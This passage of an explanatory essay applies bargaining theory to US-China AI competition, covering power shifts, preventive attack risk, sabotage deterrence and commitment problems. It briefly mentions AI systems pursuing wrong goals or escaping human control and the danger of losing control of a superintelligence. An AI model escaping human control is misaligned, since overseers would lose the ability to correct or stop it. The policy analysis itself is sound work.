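Alp Simsek and Yildiz added another reason in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (2016). In their model, bargaining power lasts until an important event, such as an election, changes it. Two optimistic sides hold out when they expect power to last longer after the event than it does now. In the example, Washington asks for 0.77 because it expects to keep its share of 0.8 permanently. If it expected to hold that share for only one period and then fall back to 0.5, it would settle for 0.527 today. Someone who thinks the first country to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently therefore has a strong reason to delay, while someone who thinks China would do the same seven months later has very little reason to.

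### Private information or different readings

Fearon's account of war leaves little room for this kind of disagreement. He argued in 1995 that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. He accepted that they might read complicated evidence differently, but treated this as a limit on their rationality. Robert Aumann had proved a related result in 1976. Two people who start with the same beliefs and then learn different things cannot keep disagreeing once each knows the other's estimate and knows that the other knows theirs. If Beijing hears that Washington expects a growing lead, it should consider what Washington may know that it doesn't, and adjust its own forecast.

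Yildiz avoids this conclusion by dropping the assumption that both sides start with the same beliefs. Dropping it seems reasonable for AI, because nobody has seen a country automate its research. Insurers, by contrast, can agree on the risk of a house fire because they have seen many fires.

Each government has private information. Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, so Americans can test them. Beijing can test the American models on sale, but not those still in development. But Beijing has a better chance than Washington of finding out how many chips have been smuggled into China.

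But private information cannot explain all of the disagreement, and two governments could still disagree after sharing all their secrets. CAISI and Stanford both measured public models, but CAISI found a gap of eight months and Stanford concluded that the gap had effectively closed. Most of the forecasters who expect the lead to grow or shrink also rely on public evidence. They can agree that China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and still disagree about how much that matters.

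### What could bring the forecasts together

New models are the most frequent evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Kimi K2.6 seemed to cut the lag by three months with a slightly higher score, so a single release can make China look as though it is catching up or falling behind. Several years of results on tests chosen in advance would be more convincing.

Chip production gives slower but clearer evidence, because some of the forecasts are specific enough to check. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be no more than 6 per cent of Nvidia's, even at the top of its uncertainty range. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and will have 141,000 in early 2028. If Huawei is still making only about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 and Chinese models are still seven months behind, it will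 be hard to argue that compute determines the size of the US lead. A gap of two years would instead make it hard to argue that efficiency and copying can replace chips.

Joint testing could settle some disputes about the current size of the US lead. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together and switched off the safeguards on the closed American models used for comparison, so that refusals would not lower their scores. Washington is very unlikely to give Beijing that kind of access. But the two governments could run an agreed set of tests on publicly available models, which would at least narrow disagreements like the one over DeepSeek V4. The results would not show how much better the next models will be.

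Greater openness could also alarm the side that is behind. In the earlier example of a state hiding its growth, the rival attacked, whatever it was offered, once it thought the chance of a large rise was above about 47 per cent. If joint tests or a look at unreleased models persuaded Beijing that the United States was about to pull far ahead, Beijing would be willing to concede more, as McGuire hopes when he argues that China would negotiate seriously if it saw a wide and rapidly growing gap. But it would still have no assurance that Washington would keep its promises later, and it would have a reason to act before the gap widened. Tests of released models carry less of this risk, because they mainly show how strong the United States is today.

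## When one state rises in AI and the other in industry

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on how the AI gap will develop, they could still disagree about which of them is the rising state. Most writers on power shifts treat China as rising and the United States as declining. China has been gaining in factories, ships and warheads for decades, but the United States may be pulling ahead in AI. Which state is rising overall then depends on how much each field contributes to power.

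### Two kinds of power

Suppose bargaining power has two components, AI and industry. The United States holds 0.7 of the two countries' AI power and 0.5 of their industrial power, and both governments expect these shares to move to 0.9 and 0.35 in the next period and stay there. If AI makes up a fraction w of power, the overall American share is

w × its share of AI + (1 − w) × its share of industry.

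The American share of overall power changes by 0.2w − 0.15(1 − w), where w is the fraction of power that AI makes up, so it rises only if w is above 0.15/0.35, or about 43 per cent. If Washington thinks AI makes up 60 per cent of power, it expects the American share to rise from 0.62 to 0.68. If Beijing thinks AI makes up 25 per cent, it expects that share to fall from 0.55 to 0.49. The two governments agree on every fact about chips and factories, so joint tests of AI models wouldn't reduce their disagreement.

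With a discount factor of 0.9, each government's belief about w determines the least it will accept in a permanent settlement.

| Weight of AI, according to Washington | Weight of AI, according to Beijing | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

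In the top row both states think they are rising, and together they want more than there is to divide, so they wait. In the bottom row both think they are declining. They could easily agree on a settlement if someone could enforce it, but otherwise each has a reason to act before its position gets worse.

The top row is probably closer to the present. According to Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the Trump administration claims in its AI plan that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. China's AI community is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is. Each government may also tend to value most what its own country does best.

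The 43 per cent threshold assumes the weights stay fixed. CSET's *National Power After AI* points out that the Industrial Revolution made new resources central to national power, and AI could do the same. If AI makes up 30 per cent of power today, its weight has to reach only about 38 per cent in the next period for the American share to rise.

The threshold also assumes that strength in one field can make up for weakness in the other, but military power may require both. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that it will depend on drone factories, AI, training data from real combat, and governments' ability to overcome resistance from established interests. Suppose each state's power is its AI share with exponent w, multiplied by its industrial share with exponent 1 − w. The United States then gains on China if w is above about 31 per cent, because China, with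 only a tenth of AI power, cannot make full use of its factories.

Ferguson nevertheless expects China to benefit most, because he thinks it is close to the United States in AI and far ahead in drones. Chinese manufacturers may make 8 to 15 million drones this year, while the Pentagon's plan aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027. If he is right, the United States is the state with too little of one component. (The Chinese figure includes civilian drones, so it overstates the military gap.)

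### The industrial balance

China's lead in industry is large on most measures. The manufacturing figures below come from Cargoson's *Quanto vale a indústria de manufatura global?*. The two GDP figures come from Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* and Brandspur's *China Leads Global Economy Rankings As Nigeria Emerges Africa’s Biggest Economy* (2026), both based on International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections. The robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics, and the warhead estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The figures for ships and electricity are approximate.

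| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing, 2005 | 22% | 9% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 2024 | 17% | 28% |
| Share of commercial shipbuilding, 2024 | About 0.1% | More than half |
| Electricity generated, 2024 (terawatt-hours) | 4,400 | 10,000 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2026 | $31.8 trillion | $20.7 trillion |
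| GDP adjusted for local prices, 2026 | $31.8 trillion | $43.5 trillion |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles, January 2025 | 3,700 | 600 |

Which economy is larger depends on how GDP is measured. GDP at market exchange rates shows what a country can buy abroad, such as foreign chips. GDP adjusted for local prices better indicates how many soldiers it can pay or ships it can build at home. The United States has about 61 per cent of the two countries' combined GDP by the first measure and 42 per cent by the second, so the 0.5 in the example falls in between.

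The trend in manufacturing is less certain than the current gap. ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025) reports a UN projection that the American share will be 11 per cent by 2030. For that to happen, the share would have to fall further in the six years from 2024, when it was 17 per cent, than it did in the previous nineteen. China's share has also slipped recently, from about 30 per cent in 2021 and 2022, according to Opportimes (2025).

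China's nuclear buildup is the clearest case of a state rising from far behind. China has been adding about 100 warheads a year, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. At 100 a year, it would take about three decades to match the current American stockpile. But China needs far fewer warheads than that to be confident that some would survive an American attack, so the first few hundred probably changed its bargaining power more than the next thousand will.

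### How AI turns into power

A state that leads in AI still has to convert its lead into something that affects its rivals. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more control over the information that people around the world see
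- new military capabilities
- AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or escape human control
- political effects of the changes AI brings

Stokes argues that AGI would help only where it could do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The last two items on his list could easily weaken the leader. For example, if AI put many Americans out of work and divided the country, the US share of AI power could rise while US bargaining power fell. The first item makes AI power and industrial power harder to separate, because AI that ran factories well would increase industrial power too.

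Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks spreading AI through the economy matters more than inventing it. In an interview republished in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), he compares AI to electricity. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States had spread it most widely. American productivity didn't benefit until four decades after the first dynamo, because electrification depended on other inventions, such as steam turbines. Ding expects AI to take decades as well.

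In his view, we can learn little about which country is rising from which has the best AI laboratory, and it isn't obvious which country is ahead in using AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Microsoft's estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese. China still had about 2.6 times as many users because its population is much larger. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, attributes China's difficulty with adoption to regulation and a shortage of skilled people, among other things. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Culbreth's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (2026), thinks China is concentrating on spreading AI. Kahl expects a split within AI, with American companies selling the most advanced services and Chinese companies leading in cheaper models and in putting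 AI into machines.

If Ding is right about the delay, Washington could prefer settling now to waiting. Suppose AI makes up 60 per cent of power and the industrial shift happens next year, but the AI shift takes ten years. The American share then falls from 0.62 to 0.56 and stays there until the AI shift raises it to 0.68. The delay lowers the least the United States should accept in a permanent settlement from 0.67 to 0.61. It would therefore gain slightly by fixing today's share of 0.62, even though it expects to end up stronger.

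Others expect AI to produce a lasting lead. RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which the leader uses AI widely and reinvests the profits until followers can no longer catch up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the leader in AI could outgrow all other countries combined without attacking anyone. In a separate RAND growth model, embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If the United States alone got that boost on top of the IMF's forecasts for 2027, it would still need almost 16 years to overtake China in GDP adjusted for local prices. Growth would have to be much faster than that to contradict Ding's claim that the contest will take decades.

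But Ding's argument is about economic growth, and he told the Senate that it had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security (Ding 2023). A state could use a few very capable hacking systems against a rival without waiting for AI to spread through its economy. The weight of AI may therefore be low in a long economic contest but high in a crisis next year.

### Trading across the two fields

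A state losing ground in one field should want an early agreement there and prefer to wait in the field where it is gaining. Each government's position on arms control roughly fits this. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which favours a tougher American policy, says China strongly prefers international arms control on AI. In 2020 the United States wanted China to join its nuclear arms talks with Russia. China refused, and a senior Chinese official said China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level.

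The two governments could agree to freeze their shares of power in both fields at once. In the example, the United States would keep 0.7 of AI power, although waiting would give it the equivalent of a permanent 0.88. It would also keep 0.5 of industrial power, whereas waiting would leave it with the equivalent of a permanent 0.365. Washington would favour the freeze if it thinks AI makes up less than 43 per cent of power, and Beijing would favour it if it thinks AI makes up more. A simple freeze therefore attracts both only when each thinks its own overall power is declining, as in the bottom row of the earlier table.

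If both think they are rising, the opposite trade is possible. If Washington puts 60 per cent of the weight on AI and Beijing puts 25, both would expect to gain if China gave up another 0.05 of AI power in exchange for 0.05 of industrial power. But this trade would be a bet on which field matters more. Each state would become very weak in one kind of power, and one of them would have misjudged how much it needed the kind it gave up, so governments that want to hedge would probably refuse.

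A freeze would also be harder for China to enforce than for the United States. American satellites can watch Chinese shipyards and missile silos, but China would find it much harder to see whether an American company was secretly training a larger model. Ferguson rejects trading export controls for an AI treaty because companies and governments can hide or falsify software and data. In a freeze, China would bear most of the risk of such cheating, because the United States is the side that would have to hold back in AI.

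The concessions would also take effect at different speeds. The United States could ease its chip controls in a month, but if China closed some of its shipyards, the balance of shipping would take years to change, so Washington might give up part of its lead in AI well before it received much in return. Warheads would be harder to trade because the United States also needs them to deter Russia. The people who lose from a trade would also differ from those who gain. American AI companies would give up growth to protect jobs in American shipyards, so they would probably lobby against it.

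### Is China already at its peak?

In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that China's power is close to its peak because its workforce is shrinking, its debts are heavy and its neighbours are increasingly hostile. They think states are most dangerous when a long rise is ending, because their leaders have large ambitions and little time left to achieve them. Their main examples are Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941, and they consider the 2020s the most dangerous decade. Unlike Copeland's theory of decline, theirs does not require the dangerous state to be the strongest military power.

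The historical cases don't fit very well. Germany's economy was still growing in 1914, and its generals worried that Russia was growing faster. Japan's economy grew from 15 per cent of the American economy in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940, according to Monteiro and Debs. By late 1941, Japanese leaders had good reason to expect decline, but largely because the United States had cut off their oil.

Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors replied in 2022 that China's military power would keep growing even as its economy slowed, so its leaders could wait. Evan Medeiros objected in 2024 that Chinese leaders do not believe their country has peaked. His objection matters more for bargaining theory, because a state that expects to keep rising has no reason to hurry, even if it is mistaken.

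China's growth is slowing but is still expected to exceed that of the United States. Its economy grew by 5 per cent in 2025, and the IMF forecasts growth of 4.5 per cent in 2026 and 4 per cent in 2027, compared with 2.3 per cent a year in the United States (SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026)). At market exchange rates, however, China's share of world GDP fell from a record 18.5 per cent in 2021 to 16.6 per cent in 2025, according to StatisticsTimes' *China GDP* (2026).

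Prices explain part of the difference. The IMF expects consumer prices to rise by 3.6 per cent in the United States and 1 per cent in China in 2026. Adding these to real growth gives nominal growth of about 5.9 per cent for the United States and 5.5 per cent for China, so China would fall slightly further behind in dollars even if its exchange rate held steady. Weak prices are also a symptom of weak demand within China. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) found that strong exports had made up for this weakness in late 2025, but other countries may not keep absorbing those exports.

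Brands and Beckley were right that China's economy would slow down, but it hasn't shrunk, and China hasn't attacked Taiwan. They predicted a higher risk of war, not certain war, so a few peaceful years are only slight evidence against them. AI could give their argument a different basis, because a Chinese government that thought AI made up most of national power and expected the American lead to grow would see its position worsening even if its economy grew by 4 per cent a year.

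### When a constrained state fights

Monteiro and Debs attribute wars like Japan's to an imbalance of power, regardless of which way power is shifting. In their model, the weaker state invests too little because the stronger one cannot promise not to exploit or restrict the weaker state's economy. If the weaker state gains power later, it can demand better terms and invest more, so peace becomes more valuable. War is therefore more likely before a rising state grows strong than after.

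In the earlier investment example, the waste from low investment exceeds the cost of war if the weaker state's chance of winning is below about 35 per cent. If we treat China's future share of bargaining power in the two-component example as its chance of winning, that chance falls below this level when AI makes up more than about 55 per cent of power. In this model, China's industrial growth makes a Chinese attack less likely, whereas in the usual models it gives the United States a stronger reason to attack first.

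Expecting war can also make war more likely. A stronger state that expects war will squeeze its rival harder, so the rival has less to lose by fighting. In the version with no last period, patient states can avoid this only if the squeeze has a small enough effect on who would win. If efficient production is worth 1 per period and war lowers each state's payoff by 0.1 per period, the squeeze can change the weaker state's chance of winning by at most 0.2.

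Two conditions limit the pressure a stronger state can put on a weaker one, and China meets the first better than Japan did. The first is that the weaker state has a large economic sphere of its own. China's economy is about 65 per cent the size of the American one at market exchange rates, and it can retaliate by restricting rare earths. The second is that international rules deter states from singling out one country, but these rules have done little to stop American chip controls.

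The model also assumes that the stronger state can affect everything the weaker one produces. Chip controls affect only part of China's economy, so the waste they cause is probably much smaller than in the example. Victory would also have to remove the constraint, as Japan could hope to do by capturing oilfields in the Dutch East Indies. China could not capture Nvidia's engineers in California or the Dutch factories that make the most advanced chipmaking machines.

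## Whether an AI lead could provoke a preventive attack

China might be able to damage the American AI industry by force, though it could not capture it. If the United States were about to build AI that gave it lasting power over China, damage might be enough, because it would delay the United States. Some writers therefore expect a large lead in AI to tempt the trailing state into a preventive attack. Others think this very unlikely, mostly because both countries have nuclear weapons.

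### Four premises

The argument for expecting an attack has four premises. The trailing state expects AI to give its rival decisive power, and it sees this coming early enough to act. It doesn't believe any promise the rival makes about how it will use that power. It can also stop the rival in time without bringing something worse on itself.

The third premise is the commitment problem. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney points out that other countries could accept a rival's superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if the rival could guarantee to leave them alone and share the wealth. They would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

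People who accept this logic can still disagree sharply about the first premise. Delaney estimates that a country that alone had superintelligence would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A reader who had also looked into the question put the chance below 10 per cent, because almost none of the proposed military uses would reliably stop nuclear retaliation. Another reader expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product for some time, so rivals would react to it as they did to computers rather than nuclear weapons.

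The risk of attack also depends on the size of the lead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not make the United States dominant. China would probably be safe if its AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI. But a small lead could grow quickly once one side had automated AI research.

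### How much risk the trailing state would run

Suppose two states equally share a prize worth 1 per period, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. The trailing state sees a 50 per cent chance that the leader will gain decisive power next period and take the whole prize from then on. Otherwise the shares stay equal. If the trailing state waits, it expects 0.5 today and 0.25 in each later period, for a discounted total of 2.75.

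An attack has a 50 per cent chance of removing the danger for good, which would leave the trailing state with half the prize in every period, worth 5. If the attack fails, the trailing state is back to 2.75. A limited attack is therefore worth 3.875 on average. But it might escalate to a nuclear war, which the trailing state counts as a loss of 20, twice what the whole flow of prizes is worth. If e is the chance of escalation, attacking is better than waiting when

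(1 − e) × 3.875 − 20e > 2.75,

or when e is below about 4.7 per cent. The other rows of the table each change one assumption.

| Assumption | Risk of nuclear war below which attacking pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.7% |
| The leader has only a 10% chance of gaining decisive power | 0.9% |
| Decisive power is ten periods away | 1.8% |
| The attack has only a 10% chance of working | 1.0% |
| A successful attack delays the leader by only two periods | 0.9% |

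If the chance of decisive power and the chance of success are both 10 per cent, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone who rejects even one premise can find the whole argument unconvincing.

Concessions today don't help much. Even if the leader gave up its entire share this period, the trailing state would still attack at any risk below about 2.6 per cent. A believable promise of half the prize in every period would remove the motive to attack.

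The trailing state will accept a much higher risk of escalation if its leaders fear for their country's survival. If they think domination by the rival would be as bad as a nuclear war, they will attack whenever the risk of escalation is below about 33 per cent.

### What nuclear weapons leave for AI to change

Fearon disputes the first premise. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, he argues that AI could cancel the effects of nuclear weapons only by letting its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or by giving the owner a near-perfect defence. He thinks both are unlikely, even for superintelligence.

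A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The target could make the strike harder by using decoys and disconnecting its control systems from outside networks. A perfect missile defence faces even worse obstacles in physics and engineering, and a rival could respond by delivering its weapons some other way.

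Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of the American population, 2 per cent of the Chinese population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. An economic boom driven by AI would therefore not allow the United States to invade China. Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win such a crisis even if it is weaker. A country that led in AI could not extract much from a nuclear rival on matters the rival considered vital.

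This puts Fearon's view near the second row of the table. If he is right, a preventive attack would risk nuclear war to avoid a fairly small loss.

His argument is more convincing about conquest than about smaller stakes. He accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, and mentions the possibility that China would try to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that if only one side could disable the other's military communications, its conventional forces could be much stronger for a while. A lead in AI could therefore matter a great deal in bargaining over Taiwan even if it never threatened Beijing or Washington.

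### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher with a chapter in the same Perry World House collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what AI can do. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain the ability to disarm it in a first strike has the same reason to attack as one that is right. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but sees more danger in a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues also warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

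Clark (2025) concludes in *Import AI 430* that telling political leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, even though telling them seems obviously right. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark has some influence over what leaders hear. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI while its rival feels insecure. He admits that Washington has little influence over this message compared with companies that need to attract investors.

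Neither government currently seems to hold the beliefs on which the argument depends. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case an attack would destroy the research it hoped to learn from. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

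Beliefs can change quickly, though, and an attack isn't the only dangerous response to falling behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that foreign governments might instead develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep pace with the United States.

### Fast enough to be decisive, slow enough to stop

The first two premises are in tension. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI improves gradually, other states can build their own and keep up, or see that the leader is going to win and interfere well before it does. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires a sudden leap. But a rival has to attack before the leap, when it has the least evidence that one is coming.

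An attack is less attractive when the trailing state is unsure whether its rival will produce superintelligence. If it discovers a project with a one in five chance of doing so, and superintelligence would give the rival a 50 per cent chance of decisive power, the overall chance of decisive power is only 10 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that a serious project would be hard to hide, because rivals could monitor its energy use, its supply chain and its researchers. They describe three conditions under which a state could race for superintelligence without a large risk of war:

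- Its rivals have not realised what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing, and the state has no reason to race either.
- It can keep its progress secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale.
- Its rivals believe they can win. This requires such a close race that neither side can spare time for safety.

If rivals can steal the leader's AI research, they keep up and the race achieves little. Preventing the theft gives them more reason to attack, and it may also require concentrating the work in one place, which makes it an easier target.

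Mazarr, who also works at RAND, doubts there will be a leap. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and he thinks many of its benefits will take years to arrive because people still have to test discoveries and build factories. If he is right, no single step would give one country absolute power or give the other an obvious moment to attack. This is a good reason to expect less pressure for an attack, but as the earlier example of a twenty-year shift showed, sufficiently patient states may still fight over a slow change if it is large enough.

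Two other contributors to the Perry World House collection disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. In the model, openness reduces attacks based on mistakes, while speed increases the pressure for attacks based on accurate forecasts. Kreps's proposal would help only if the first effect were larger.

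### Sabotage as a deterrent

In the best-known version of the argument, the threat of attack is a source of stability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical damage. States would do this because a rival could threaten their survival by either controlling a superintelligence or losing control of one. Since every state would expect sabotage, none would dare to make such a bid. The proposal supports this threat by limiting the spread of advanced chips and staying competitive in AI.

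Sabotage could stop the shift in power that makes promises worthless. The situation resembles the one in the earlier model of secret weapons programmes, where even a 25 per cent chance of detection was enough to stop a state from arming, although in that model the rival knew what it was looking for.

Mazarr thinks such a regime would fail. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no clear threshold for acting. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack, so the threat of attack would give both countries a reason to hurry. They would watch each other with near paranoia. He also argues that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear deterrence rested on neither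 side being able to win by striking first, while this regime relies on both being ready to strike first.

His first objection is strong against a plan to destroy a whole industry but weaker against a plan to delay one project, which is all that Hendrycks and colleagues need. However, an attacker who only delayed the project would have to risk nuclear war again each time it recovered.

That risk depends on the kind of attack. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war. Mueller agrees that an attack below some threshold would probably not bring a nuclear response, although neither side can be certain where the threshold is. A state that expects its role to stay secret is also hard to deter with threats of retaliation. But an attack small enough to hide will usually do less damage. Covert sabotage therefore seems more plausible than open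 attack, but also less likely to stop a determined country from building superintelligence.

### Preventing a monopoly or keeping one

RAND has studied the conditions for an attack most systematically. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. As Clark reports, their framework has four main variables:

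- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which a stronger rival makes excessive demands

Leaders face the most pressure to attack when they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. They face less pressure if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a trailing country then has time to catch up.

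The fourth variable explains how an unlikely war could still happen. Leaders might gamble on war if they believed that they would otherwise be at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, and that force could prevent this without a general war.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a reworded version of the same study, repeats this finding. A country that already has AGI becomes the declining state once its rival is about to get it too, so the leading state may also have a reason to attack, although most discussion assumes that the trailing state would be the attacker.

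In the model, the monopolist might be more dangerous than the trailing state because it would know what AGI can do, whereas the trailing state has to guess, and because it could use AGI in the attack. Suppose the United States has a monopoly worth 0.8 of the prize in each period, and a Chinese AGI would cut this to 0.5 from the next period on. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working and nuclear war is again a loss of 20, the United States should attack if the risk of nuclear war is below about 5 per cent. If its AI raises the chance of success to 80 per cent, the threshold rises to about 8 per cent.

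In a study for CNAS, Stokes recommends an exercise on when the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Such exercises can show how people reason under pressure, but they provide little evidence of how likely a war is, because their designers decide how powerful the AI will be. Katzke and Futerman cite one game about a race to transformative AI in which runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict, but the players had to accept the premise that AI would be transformative.

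### A race that defeats its own purpose

If leaders do accept the first premise, racing looks much less attractive. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence will bring decisive military power must also accept that rivals have reason to attack, though they do not themselves claim that it will bring such power. The same assumption makes losing control of the AI more dangerous, because its developers would then face something stronger than any army. Whoever controlled it, whether a company or a few officials, would also have decisive power over their own country. Fearon makes the related point that if AI could do anything that physics allows, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

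Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state prefers to race whatever the other does. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other will. In their example, restraint on both sides is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the paper's table swaps these last two payoffs, which would contradict its own description of the game.)

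With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the rival would have to be more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. If mutual restraint were worth less than winning the race alone, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The conclusion therefore depends on whether governments agree that winning would be dangerous, and an official who is confident of controlling the AI will not think so.

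The paper explains how a government could knowingly take the risk. Suppose Washington believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. If Washington considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build its own. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse that choice.

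### Making an attack less attractive

Writers recommend different precautions partly because they expect different kinds of shift.

| Position | Size of the shift | Speed | Attack | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Could give one state dominance | Fast | Sabotage is feasible | Rivals will notice a bid for dominance |
| Katzke and Futerman | Decisive, if racing makes sense at all | Very fast | Might stay limited | A large project is hard to hide |
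| Burdette and Demelash | Depends on what leaders expect | Faster is more dangerous | Depends on its cost and effect | Not a separate variable |
| Fearon | Small between nuclear powers | Slowed by production and organisation | Risks nuclear escalation | Military success is hard to predict |
| Mueller | Depends on what leaders expect | Years from AGI to wide use | Subtle attacks are harder to deter | Progress is hard to monitor |
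| Mazarr | No absolute advantage | Gradual and uneven | Too many targets | No clear threshold |

In the Perry World House collection, Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. A state can protect its AI so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or make peace more attractive than attacking.

Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. Burdette and Demelash favour dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient, along with preparing to counter a rival's new military capabilities. Such measures threaten nobody, but the state has to pay for them in advance, they may slow its own progress, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller also counts pre-emptive strikes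 on the rival's means of attack as protection, although they could start the war they were meant to avoid.

Threatening retaliation is relatively inexpensive, and the US and Chinese militaries already deter large attacks. But a threat to damage the attacker's AI in return may not deter a country that is losing the AI race, since it has less to lose from an exchange of attacks. Threatening a heavier punishment would deter more if the attacker believed the threat, but carrying it out would be more dangerous. Either way, the victim has to work out who attacked, so Mueller considers the ability to trace covert attacks worth having whatever else a state does.

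The third approach, reassurance, is the only one that addresses the reason for attacking. Mueller thinks that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941. He considers reassurance difficult between the two countries today, but warns against assuming that their hostility is permanent. Reassurance can also conflict with protection, because a state that left its data centres open to attack to reassure its rival would give up the safety of hardening them.

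## How a rising state can make its promises believable

A rising state that fears an attack could offer to settle early and promise to keep the terms once it is stronger. Its rival has reason to believe the promise only if something will still hold the rising state to the deal when it is most powerful. Most ways of making promises believable work while the two sides are roughly equal and weaken as one pulls ahead.

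### A penalty for breaking the deal

In the earlier example, a penalty of slightly more than 0.03 per period was enough to hold a rising state to a deal at 0.77 when it could later have got 0.80. A larger penalty makes more deals possible. In the version where delay reduced each state's payoff by 0.1 and carried a 20 per cent risk of attack, both states preferred any deal that permanently gave the rising state between 0.67 and 0.73 to waiting. But the rising state could get 0.80 after its rise, so it would break all of these deals unless the penalty was large enough.

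| Penalty per period for a breach | Deals that both prefer to waiting and the rising state would keep |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

If the penalty for breaking a deal is larger than the gain, even a rising state that badly wants to break it will keep it, so the declining state doesn't need to know its rival's intentions.

### Accepting limits at the peak

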